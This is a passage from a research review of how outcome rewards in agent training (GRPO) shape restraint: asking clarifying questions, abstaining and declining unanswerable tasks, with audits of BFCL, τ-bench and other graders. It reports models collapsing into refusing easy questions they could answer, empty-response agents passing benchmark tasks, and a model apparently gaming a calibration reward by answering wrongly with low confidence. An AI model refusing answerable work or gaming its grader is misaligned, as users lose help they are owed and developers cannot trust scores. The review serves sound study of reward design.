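Mistakes by simulated users can also distort the reward. *AutoForge* (2025) found that the simulated users in its training sometimes give wrong information or take wrong actions, which can make a task impossible. The grader then penalises the agent for correct work. *AutoForge* excludes these runs from training. If it kept them, the agents that relied most on the user's answers would probably be penalised most, and training would discourage them from asking.

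Simulated users also differ, as the forum post supposed. Meituan varies how willing its users are to talk and how much they disclose, and it expects the model to ask as few questions as possible and make each one useful. Rewarding this could also discourage an agent from confirming a risky step. Nobody has shown that such differences between users lead agents to continue when they should stop.

### How many groups contain a comparison

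GRPO can compare restraint with its alternatives only when a group contains both. If each attempt shows restraint with probability q, independently of the others, a group of n attempts is mixed with probability

$$P = 1 - q^n - (1-q)^n$$

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every attempt shows restraint and the chance that none does. The formula comes from *Explore More, Drift Less*, which applies it to task success. If the agent passes a task 5% of the time, a group of 8 attempts contains both passes and failures 34% of the time, and a group of 32 does 81% of the time.

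If an agent shows restraint in 2% of its attempts at a task that calls for it, about 15% of groups of 8 attempts will include both restrained and unrestrained ones. The agent can learn when restraint is rewarded only from these mixed groups. If 1% of training tasks call for restraint, mixed groups make up about 0.15% of all groups, or one in 670. The 1% is an assumption, since no developer's figure is available.

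| Attempts that show restraint | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 32 | Useful groups of 8 in every 10,000, if 1% of tasks are restraint episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 1 |
| 2% | 14.9% | 47.6% | 15 |
| 10% | 57.0% | 96.6% | 57 |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | 99 |

The software-repair training in *Explore More, Drift Less* ran for 260 steps with 64 tasks each, or 16,640 groups of 16 attempts. At the same 1% and 2% rates, about 46 of those groups would contain a useful comparison.

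Rewarding restraint requires both a mixed group and a grader that scores the restrained attempts higher. Training on the other 99% of tasks discourages restraint. If the agent also asks a question in 2% of its attempts at these ordinary tasks, and nobody answers, up to 1,477 groups in every 10,000 contain a question that can only tie or lose, while 15 contain one that could win. The agent must therefore learn to tell the two kinds of task apart from very few examples.

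Developers can change these numbers. Raising the share of restraint episodes from 1% to 10% gives ten times as many useful groups. Raising q from 2% to 10%, perhaps by prompting the agent to consider asking, gives nearly four times as many. Under the paper's rule for choosing group size, getting a mixed group with probability τ takes at least about ln(1 − τ)/ln(1 − q) attempts, or 80 attempts for an 80% chance at q = 2%. The paper calls this a rough guide because the rule treats attempts as independent. The figures describe only the start of training. If restraint earns more reward, q rises and mixed groups become common, then rare again once restraint is nearly universal.

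### The case that outcome rewards can suffice

*Explore More, Drift Less* argues that outcome rewards teach long tasks well if the training is done properly. It attributes earlier failures to groups of attempts too small to contain a success and to repeated updates that narrow the model's behaviour. It proposes using groups of 32, keeping the hardest tasks, updating only once on each batch of attempts, and penalising the model for moving far from its starting point.

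The paper trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates everyday applications by writing code. Average success rose from 22.8% to 79.5% with the same limit on turns. Cutting the groups to 8 lowered the result by 16.4 points, but that run also had only a quarter as many attempts, so the effect of group size alone may be smaller. Dropping the hardest tasks lowered it by 6.0 points, and giving credit for partial progress lowered it by 1.8 points, a drop the paper treats as only suggestive. Each variant had a single training run.

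This is good evidence that a rare success can become common without step-by-step rewards. The penalty for moving away from the starting model may also matter for restraint. Late in training, the entropy (variety) of the model's outputs was 0.217 with the penalty and 0.038 without it. An agent whose behaviour narrows that far may stop asking questions altogether, leaving GRPO none to reinforce.

But the paper measured task completion, and its argument applies to restraint only if the grader counts restraint as success. If asking a question always scores 0, larger groups only contain more questions to penalise. Larger groups also don't help with an impossible task unless some way of declining can pass, because otherwise every attempt fails and no group is mixed.

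### A leaderboard that skips the question

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) ranks models by how well they use tools. Its multi-turn part has 800 items, each with a fixed sequence of user messages and a reference list of the tool calls expected at every turn. In half of the items, the designers removed either a value from the user's request or a function from the agent's tools at one turn. Under the official definition, the agent should then ask for what is missing and make no call. The next user message supplies it.

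Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that BFCL's scorer skips turns where the user leaves out needed information, because the reference list for those turns is empty. If a user asks to buy shares without naming the company, an agent gets no credit for asking which one and loses nothing on that turn by guessing, though a wrong order may cause a mismatch later. If an agent that asked then asks again before placing the order, the script doesn't answer, the turn contains no tool call, and the item fails. BFCL's maintainers added a check on the skipped turns in 2024 and removed it eight days later.

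The benchmark also contains the original version of each item, with nothing missing. Liu and Han compared the two versions in 223 pairs where the expected call changes something, such as placing an order or writing a file. They measured how often a model attempted the call when the information was complete and how often it held back when something was missing. Decision accuracy is the average of these two rates, so a model that always acts or always asks scores 50.

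| Model | Official score on the items with something missing | Acted when complete | Held back when something was missing | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1% | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
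| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.0% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 has the best decision accuracy but ranks sixth on the official score, while Qwen3.6-27B ranks first on the official score and fifth in decision accuracy. GPT-5.4's lead is small, and it came first in 77.8% of the statistical resamples, so the audit does not firmly establish which model decides best. It does show that the official ranking depends mainly on how accurately the models carry out the other turns, rather than on decision accuracy.

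Liu and Han then added a short instruction telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking or refusing. Its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category. Some of this gain reflects better work, since in about 55% of the newly passed items the model had previously asked for information, received it and then stopped making calls. But when a value was missing, it attempted a consequential call in 22.8% of cases, up from 11.4%. Its decision accuracy barely changed, because it also acted more often when it should have. An instruction to ask before guessing improved Gemma 4 31B's decision accuracy by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of the four categories.

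*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently reports the skipped turn. One model from xLAM-2, a family specialised for calling tools, scored 71.8% overall but asked a question in only 19.5% of the items with a missing value. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, scored 39.4% overall and asked in 84.0%. Zhao and colleagues also reviewed items in which a smaller xLAM-2 model failed to refuse when a function was missing. In 92.3% of them, it called the missing function.

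These audits show what a grader could reward if a developer trained against it. They can't show what a model learned, because developers rarely disclose whether they trained on anything like BFCL. GPT-5.4 held back on 78% of the incomplete turns although the leaderboard gives no credit for it, so its restraint must come from something other than that scoring. The xLAM-2 results fit the idea that heavy training on tool calls discourages asking, but the model families also differ in their starting models and training data.

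### Compliance bias

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) finds that several other benchmarks give agents an incentive to proceed without justification, which it calls compliance bias. In the database tasks of AgentBench, the grader compares only the final table with the expected one, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores the same as one that checked. GAIA, a set of questions for research assistants, grades only the final answer. WebArena, a set of website tasks, has a step limit, so an agent that spends extra turns on checks may run out of steps and score zero. The paper also cites *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which observes that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card number.

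AgentBench and GAIA neither reward nor penalise a check that doesn't change the result, while WebArena's limit can penalise it. HiL-Bench, a test of asking for help, similarly points out that current leaderboards give the same score to an agent that guesses a missing requirement and to one that asks for it. Product measures can also discourage questions, because an agent that asks more of them appears less efficient even when they are necessary.

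Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also claim that the bias originates in training, but their evidence is indirect. They rely on research showing that models trained on human ratings tend to agree with users, and they do not train an agent on the benchmarks they criticise. In their preliminary test, with 144 scenarios and seven model families, the bias took opposite forms in different families, which a shared scoring incentive alone would not explain.

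### When an empty reply passes

Graders can also reward inaction too easily. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The benchmark deliberately includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should recognise and refuse. On these tasks, an agent that does nothing also leaves the database in the state the grader checks for.

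The flaw matters when people compare models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks, and at least seven scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at 30% and o3 at 20%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%. The problem is smaller in τ-bench's retail tasks, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing passes 5 of 115. When the same paper altered one database change in a passing run, the score fell to 0. The grader therefore detects wrong actions well but can't distinguish a justified refusal from silence.

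If a developer trained on the airline tasks, the impossible requests would be restraint episodes. An attempt that changed the non-refundable ticket would fail and one that refused would pass, so GRPO would reinforce the refusal. It would equally reinforce an attempt that said nothing or gave up because it couldn't find the booking. A weak agent could also drift towards inaction, because it would rarely complete the other 62% of the tasks, and doing nothing would therefore rarely score below the group mean. The grader could prevent this by also checking that the agent looked up the fare rules and told the customer why it was refusing.

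## Training experiments on declining to answer

A training experiment is needed to find out what a model learns from a grader, because auditing the grader shows only which behaviour can earn a reward. The cleanest experiments use question answering, where a model can show restraint only by declining, usually by saying "I don't know". Researchers can train the same model twice, changing one part of the reward or the data between runs, and count how often each version declines.

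### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. Every problem had an answer, so declining never earned a reward.

Shi and colleagues then tested the models on questions that have no answer: 600 mathematical word problems, 246 altered competition problems, and 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located. After training, every model declined to answer less often on all three sets, a drop they call the hallucination tax. For example, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined to answer 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

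As a remedy, they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of the training problems so that they had no answer, for instance by deleting a necessary fact or making a condition vague. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and judged 87% of them unanswerable. In the second training run, rewritten problems replaced 10% of the originals, and only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on them. The table compares the two runs, and its last column averages the paper's scores on five sets of solvable mathematics problems.

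| Model | Declined word problems | Declined factual questions | Declined altered competition problems | Accuracy on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

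This is the clearest causal evidence that outcome rewards reduce abstention and that explicit credit restores it. The two runs used the same models and method, so abstention fell because it was never rewarded, not because of reinforcement learning itself. Rewarding abstention lowered accuracy by two to four points on average. The largest drops, of seven to ten points, came on a 40-question contest, where they amount to three or four questions.

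The models' training included unanswerable questions only in mathematics, yet three of the four models declined most of the unanswerable factual questions. But the factual test contains only questions without answers, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. The five tests of solvable problems are all mathematical, so they would not reveal whether a model also declines factual questions that have answers.

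Shi and colleagues also conclude that the models learned the limits of their own knowledge, but the reward design gives this conclusion weaker support. If a problem has an answer but is too hard for the model, declining earns 0 and a guess may earn 1, as in pass-or-fail grading. The experiment shows that models can learn to recognise a defective question, but not that they learn to admit ignorance.

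### How much practice a model needs

Shi and colleagues also tried replacing 1%, 30% and 50% of the problems. At 1%, the models declined hardly more often than when no problems were replaced. At 10%, Qwen2.5 7B declined about 80% of unanswerable questions on average, and at 30% about 95%. The smallest model's rate stayed near 15% until the share reached 30%, when it rose to about 90%. At 50%, accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, while Qwen2.5 7B Instruct lost almost no accuracy.

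The reward explains much of this pattern. Let u be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that a question has no answer, and p its chance of solving the question if there is one. Declining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, so declining is better when

$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

For a model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of question, u is simply the share of unanswerable ones in training.

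| Share of unanswerable questions | Declining pays when the chance of solving a question is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

When 50% of the problems are defective, a model that could not tell them from the sound ones would do best to decline everything. None of the models did, so they had learned to tell the difference. But a very hard problem can look defective, and as the share of defective problems grows, declining becomes the better choice in more of the doubtful cases. That probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy. At 1%, models get too little practice at declining, since only about 400 of the 40,000 problems reward it and all the others discourage it.

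### Paying for an explanation

Liang and colleagues used the same rewritten problems to train Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned it to imitate about 4,600 worked examples, some of which decline and name the missing information. They then trained it with GRPO on a mixture of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. Their reward gives credit for declining and for naming what is missing, and it penalises declining a solvable question. A small language model checks each explanation against a reference.

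| Version | Solvable questions: correct | Solvable questions: declined | Unanswerable questions: declined | Unanswerable questions: declined and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| GRPO only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
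| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The version trained only on solvable questions reproduces the hallucination tax in another model and with GRPO, although the deduction for declining made the effect stronger than outcome rewards alone would have. Abstain-R1 scores 10.3 points lower than this version on solvable questions and declines about 20 percentage points more of them. If the two are otherwise equally skilled, Abstain-R1 would have correctly answered about half of the extra questions it declined. These results suggest a larger loss in performance than the paper's main comparison does. Liang and colleagues say that Abstain-R1 preserves performance on solvable questions because it beats the untrained model.

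GRPO alone taught the model to decline, probably because the untrained model already declined occasionally. It was much less effective at teaching the model to say what was missing, which the untrained model did on only 0.6% of questions. The worked examples taught that behaviour, and GRPO then reinforced it.

Much of the ability to decline unanswerable questions was present before training. When Liang and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the untrained model declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions instead of 9.4%. Training seems to have changed mainly how readily the model declines.

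### Models that never decline

Jha and colleagues used only questions that have answers, so the model has to judge whether it knows the answer. Their reward, described earlier, gives a fixed amount r for abstaining. With r at 0.3, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers on multiple-choice medical questions fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%.

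On open-ended mathematics, GRPO raised the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter Granite model from about 50% to 66%, but the model never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it before GRPO on data in which "I don't know" replaced some of the correct answers. One version of the data replaced a random 30% of them, and another replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. After GRPO with r = −0.5, the model trained on the first version answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 39%. The model trained on the second answered only 21.3% correctly and 33.7% wrongly.

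The targeted version did worse, which is surprising because its examples contained information about what the model knew. Jha and colleagues attribute this to too much abstention, since about 60% of that model's replies were abstentions after fine-tuning and GRPO could not correct this. The targeted model was also very sensitive to r, and raising r from −0.5 to 0 increased its abstentions on mathematics from 44.4% to 96.1%. At r = 0 a model should answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being correct, and the untrained model solved about half of these problems, so 96.1% is far too many. The test sets had only around 100 questions, which is enough to show a failure this large but not to rank methods that differ by a few points.

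### A search agent with a reward for giving up

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search Wikipedia for up to 20 turns to answer questions that require several facts. It attributes such agents' invented answers to a reward that credits correct answers but not abstaining when the search fails. Its method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), rewards a correct answer with 1, a wrong answer with 0, and an abstention with an amount that depends on the question.

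They first estimate p, the probability that an agent trained without abstention answers the question correctly. The basic reward for abstaining is

$$r = 1 - \max(p,\,0.05)^{\gamma}$$

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. With a wrong answer at 0, answering pays when p is above r. With γ at 0.2, a question that the agent solves 40% of the time has an r of about 0.17, so the agent should answer. If it solves the question 10% of the time, r is about 0.37 and it should abstain. The two sides balance at a success rate of about 25%, compared with 50% when γ is 1.

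A second term corrects how often the agent abstains overall during training. If a batch of attempts contains more abstentions than the estimates imply, r falls towards −1, and if fewer, r rises towards 1.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, either directly or after first training it to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

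| Starting point | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight into GRPO | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Straight into GRPO | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | – |
| Straight into GRPO | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| After imitation | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| After imitation | 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| After imitation | 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
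| After imitation | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

After imitation, AWA-RL reduced wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 28%, but correct answers also fell by 2.3 points. Its advantage over a fixed reward is smaller when both abstain about equally often. With γ at 0.25, the agent abstained on 22.5% of questions and answered 50.9% correctly, about two points more than with a fixed reward of 0.2. The clearer benefit is that AWA-RL avoids collapse when training starts from scratch. The reported runs do not separate the effect of setting r for each question from that of the batch correction.

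### Why 0.05 was too much and 30% too little

A fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining should make an ideal agent abstain only when its chance of success is below 5%. The agent trained directly with GRPO could learn to answer about half the questions, but with this reward it abstained on 99.9% and answered none correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to refusing being easier than completing a long search.

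GRPO probably made it worse by dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of 16 attempts abstains and the other 15 fail. The abstention then has an advantage of +3.87, whether it earned 0.05 or 0.9. If one of the other attempts succeeds, an abstention that earned 0.05 has an advantage of only about −0.06. Averaged over all possible groups, a lone abstention becomes more likely whenever each other attempt has less than about a 16% chance of success, instead of the intended 5%. An agent that has not yet learned to search may well be below 16% on many questions. As abstentions multiply, fewer attempts are left that could succeed, and once all 16 abstain, the agent learns nothing from the group. The imitation-trained agent already answered 53% of questions correctly when GRPO began, so its abstentions were rarely compared only with failures.

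Zhang and colleagues also mixed unanswerable questions into the training data while keeping the ordinary pass-or-fail reward. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the imitation-trained agent abstained on only 1.8% of the benchmark questions, and on 0.3% of those in HotpotQA. Limited exploration could partly explain this, because the agent had imitated only successful searches and almost never abstained when GRPO began. But the same agent learned to abstain on 23.9% of questions when every abstention earned a reward of 0.2, so it must have tried abstaining sometimes.

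The threshold explains the difference. When unanswerable questions are mixed in, abstaining earns nothing on a question that has an answer, and the benchmarks contain only questions with answers. An agent that can tell the two kinds apart maximises its reward by answering every answerable question, however poor its chances. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as stubborn overconfidence, and the agent did answer about 42% of the questions wrongly, but the reward never made abstaining on them worthwhile. The low abstention rate also does not show what the agent would do with a question that has no answer.

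With the same 30% mixture, the agent that went straight into GRPO abstained on 52.2% of questions. The rule from the mathematics experiments fits this case better, since under that rule an agent that can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones benefits from abstaining when its chance of success is below 43%. The GRPO agent abstained on 75% of questions in the hardest benchmark, where the agent trained without unanswerable questions got 27% right, and on 37% in the easiest, where that agent got 62% right.

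### Collapse into constant refusal

Other experiments show the same collapse without search. Che and colleagues, whose theory of the drift towards refusal was described earlier, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions and penalized it for errors. In all three runs, its median probability of answering an easy question fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

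A control run gave no reward signal on the hard questions but was otherwise identical, and the model kept answering the easy ones. Losing points on hard questions had therefore caused the model to refuse easy ones in the original run. This failure can be hard to notice during training because a model that stops answering also stops losing points, so its average reward rises towards zero and the training curve appears to improve. One run with a 7-billion-parameter model recovered, but only after about 6,000 steps of near-total refusal.

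Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how large a penalty causes the collapse. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 70% of school mathematics problems correctly, so answering breaks even on average at a penalty of about 2.3 points (0.70/0.30). The model kept answering at a penalty of about 2.9, but in two separate runs with a penalty of about 9.4, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems.

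They explain how answering can survive when the penalty is just above break-even. Answering loses points at first, but the model improves with practice, and it can recover if answering becomes worthwhile before the model stops attempting it. They support this with a control on a logic task, where the model could take a safe reward for an unproved verdict or attempt a proof. In the control, proofs earned a reward at random, at the model's starting success rate, so improvement earned nothing extra. All nine control runs in which the safe reward was initially the better choice collapsed. When a program checked the proofs, five of nine matching runs survived.

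The order of training matters for the same reason. On the logic task, a model first trained with rewards only for valid proofs still attempted at least 67% of proofs after Bottman and Oblomkov introduced the safe reward. A model trained with the safe reward from the start ended up attempting 4% to 15%. Similarly, search agents collapsed totally at 0.05 without prior imitation but abstained moderately at 0.8 with it.

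Che and colleagues address this problem by taking the choice to abstain out of training. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and a separate rule then withholds low-confidence answers. The training score rewards both accurate confidence and correct answers. With this method, the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

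Rewarding only accurate confidence is risky because a model can earn the reward by ensuring that its answers are wrong and reporting low confidence in them. That may be what happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model declined about 3% of mathematics problems before training. After training with either of two standard calibration measures as the reward, it declined about 99%, including nearly all the easy ones.

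### Where the studies disagree

The studies disagree about whether a small reward for abstaining is safe. Without prior fine-tuning, Jha and colleagues' models never abstained on multiple-choice questions at an abstention reward of −0.5, whereas Zhang and colleagues' search agent collapsed at 0.05. These rewards aren't directly comparable, because Jha and colleagues deduct a point for a wrong answer and Zhang and colleagues don't. Abstaining earns more than answering when the chance of being correct is below 25% in Jha and colleagues' setting and below 5% in Zhang and colleagues', so the search agent collapsed under the weaker incentive to abstain. The main difference is probably starting skill, since Jha and colleagues' models answered 47% to 68% of their multiple-choice questions correctly before training.

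The papers also disagree about whether a model needs fine-tuning before GRPO can teach it to abstain. How often the model declined to answer before GRPO explains part of the disagreement, although the tests differ.

| Experiment | Declined before reinforcement learning | Declined afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, Granite on mathematics, r = −0.25 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, after imitation, 30% unanswerable questions | 0.0% | 1.8% |
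| Zhang and colleagues, after imitation, fixed reward of 0.2 | 0.0% | 23.9% |
| Liang and colleagues, GRPO only, unanswerable questions | 9.4% | 65.1% |
| Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, word problems, 10% mixture | 30% | 85% |

Zhang and colleagues call mixing unanswerable questions into the training data unpredictable, while Shi and colleagues found it reliable for three of their four models. Both can be right, because Shi and colleagues counted refusals of unanswerable questions and Zhang and colleagues counted refusals of answerable ones. Teaching a model that some questions have no answer does not teach it to decline the answerable questions it is likely to get wrong.

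Some fixed rewards also avoid collapse. TruthRL, a 2025 method with fixed rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors, reduced hallucination without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues suggest that answering still earned more reward on average than abstaining because of the method's choice of data and its penalty of only 1 for errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns against comparing TruthRL's gains directly with other results, because the data, grader and training settings differ.

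### From answers to actions

Neither declining a mathematics problem nor answering one wrongly in training harms anyone, so these studies could use the same penalty for every error. Setting an agent's penalties according to the harm its errors do would make some penalties much larger, bringing training closer to the conditions under which the models collapsed.

The grader in these experiments also has, or can look up, the correct answer on whether to decline. Even so, o3-mini's rewrites were wrong about one time in eight. For an agent's decision to delete something, the task's author would have to specify whether deleting it was right.

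Timing also mattered little for the search agent, which could read 20 pages and then give up, because reading a page changes nothing. A coding agent has to stop before a harmful deletion. Che and colleagues' remedy lets the model answer first and withholds the answer later, so a coding agent cannot use it unchanged. A program would have to check the agent's stated confidence before each dangerous command.

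Finally, these models received no replies. On unanswerable questions, Abstain-R1 earned most of its reward for saying what was missing, but the episode ended there, so the model never practiced using a reply.

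## Training experiments on asking and stopping during a task

Most experiments on asking use a simulated user that knows what the request left out and can answer the agent's questions. They can therefore test the earlier prediction that outcome rewards reinforce a question when the reply supplies information that affects the score.

### When to ask and what to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models to answer questions about financial tables. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous. In one example, the user asks for the operating loss carryforward without giving a year, and the table lists different figures for 2018 and 2019. At each turn the model can reason, ask the user a question or give its answer. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended year and instructed never to reveal any figures. A program scores the final answer from 0 to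 1 by its overlap with the correct one.

Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards. The asymmetric bonus depends on a label that says whether the request is ambiguous.

| Request | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the model estimates that a request is ambiguous with probability u. Asking earns an average bonus of 0.3u − 0.3(1 − u), and not asking earns −0.3u, so asking earns more when u is above one third. If the model also gained 0.3 for not asking about a clear request, instead of the zero in the table, the threshold would rise to one half. The threshold falls below one third if the question also improves the answer.

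The other reward, counterfactual information gain, measures how much the user's reply helped. A frozen reference model, whose weights do not change during training, estimates the likelihood of the correct answer y* twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed:

$$\text{IG} = \ln P(y^* \mid \text{with the reply}) - \ln P(y^* \mid \text{without the reply})$$

The trainer limits this value to between −0.5 and 2, multiplies it by 0.3 and assigns the result as reward to the turn in which the model asked. Suppose the reference model gives the correct figure a likelihood of 0.30 at first and 0.90 after the reply "as of December 31, 2019". The gain is ln(0.90/0.30), or about 1.10, so the reward for the question is 0.33. If the model asks only for more context and the user repeats the request, the likelihood might rise to 0.33, for a reward of 0.03.

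CIGAsk samples five attempts at each request. Suppose two ask which year and answer correctly, one asks for more context and answers wrongly, and two answer immediately, one correctly by luck. The mean of the final rewards is 0.66 and the standard deviation is about 0.61. The trainer standardises the credit for questions separately, across only the questions in the group, and adds it to the advantage of the turn that contains the question.

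| Attempt | Answer score | Bonus | Final reward | Advantage of the run | Extra for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which year, answers correctly (two attempts) | 1 | +0.3 | 1.3 | +1.05 | +0.71 |
| Asks for more context, answers wrongly | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 | −0.59 | −1.41 |
| Guesses correctly | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | +0.07 | – |
| Guesses wrongly | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.57 | – |

If only the answer were scored, the lucky guess and the useful questions would all have an advantage of +0.82. Under CIGAsk, the useful questions get +1.75 and the lucky guess gets almost zero. The vague question gets −2.00, which is lower than the score for a wrong guess.

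The trainer compares questions only with each other, so a lone question in a group gets no extra credit, however useful it was. The information-gain reward can therefore improve the questions of a model that already asks, but it does little to make a model start asking. Li and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model with each reward removed in turn.

| Rewards added to the answer score | Answer score on the test | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
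|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Asymmetric bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The top row is close to a direct test of outcome rewards with a user available. Before reinforcement learning, the model had trained on about 1,300 example conversations with clarifying questions, but it never asked anything on the test. After 300 steps of training on the answer score, it asked questions on 8.7% of ambiguous requests, a small change in the predicted direction. The change may be small because the model rarely asked questions during training. If it asks in 2% of its attempts, fewer than one in ten groups of five attempts contains a question, and most of those groups concern clear requests. Directly rewarding the decision to ask had a far larger effect.

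It also produced many needless questions. If 16% of the test requests are ambiguous, as in the dataset overall, the full method asks about 14 necessary questions and 22 needless ones per 100 requests. The same method did better when the starting model was Gemma-2-9B, which asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

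An agent also asks less when its simulated user gives unreliable answers. When a 3-billion-parameter model played the user, the trained agent asked for clarification on only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues checked eight of that model's replies and found that only one matched the user's intention. A 7-billion-parameter model got all eight right, and the agent trained with it asked for clarification on 85.6% of ambiguous requests. *AutoForge* avoided this risk by discarding runs in which the simulated user made mistakes.

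### Rewarding questions without running the task

Scoring a coding agent's questions by the final result takes a lot of compute, since each set of questions needs a complete run. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) avoided this with CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that only writes questions. A separate coding agent, which they did not train, receives the answers and does the work.

They first studied which missing information hurts most. They had GPT-5 rewrite bug reports from SWE-bench Verified with some details removed, which cut the coding agent's success from 43.8% to 23.7%. Descriptions of the error appeared to matter most, although the confidence intervals for the different kinds of information overlapped. They then trained CLARITI with GRPO, using the average of four scores from a judging model:

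- the share of questions whose answers are not already in the report
- the share that are specific to this bug and do not repeat one another
- the share whose answers appear in the full version of the report
- how much the information they ask for had mattered to success in the earlier analysis

If a set of questions fails one check, it earns nothing and the remaining checks don't run. Without this rule, the model could get a high third score by asking for information already in the report.

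The test used 250 shortened bug reports from software projects that were not in the training set, with a simulated user who answered from the full report.

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after imitation training only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report | 41.6% | – |

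CLARITI recovered three quarters of the success lost by shortening the reports. It solved only three more of the 250 tasks than GPT-5, so the two are best regarded as equal, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Without the score for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, little better than when no questions were asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to useless questions cluttering the information the coding agent receives.

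This measure of answerability would count against a question about permission. People rarely write in a bug report whether anyone still needs an old database table, so the judge would class a question about that as unanswerable. CLARITI also asks only before the work starts, whereas an agent often discovers a risky step halfway through. In one test case CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions the user could not answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe CLARITI's not asking as a likely by-product of the reward instead of a learned decision to abstain.

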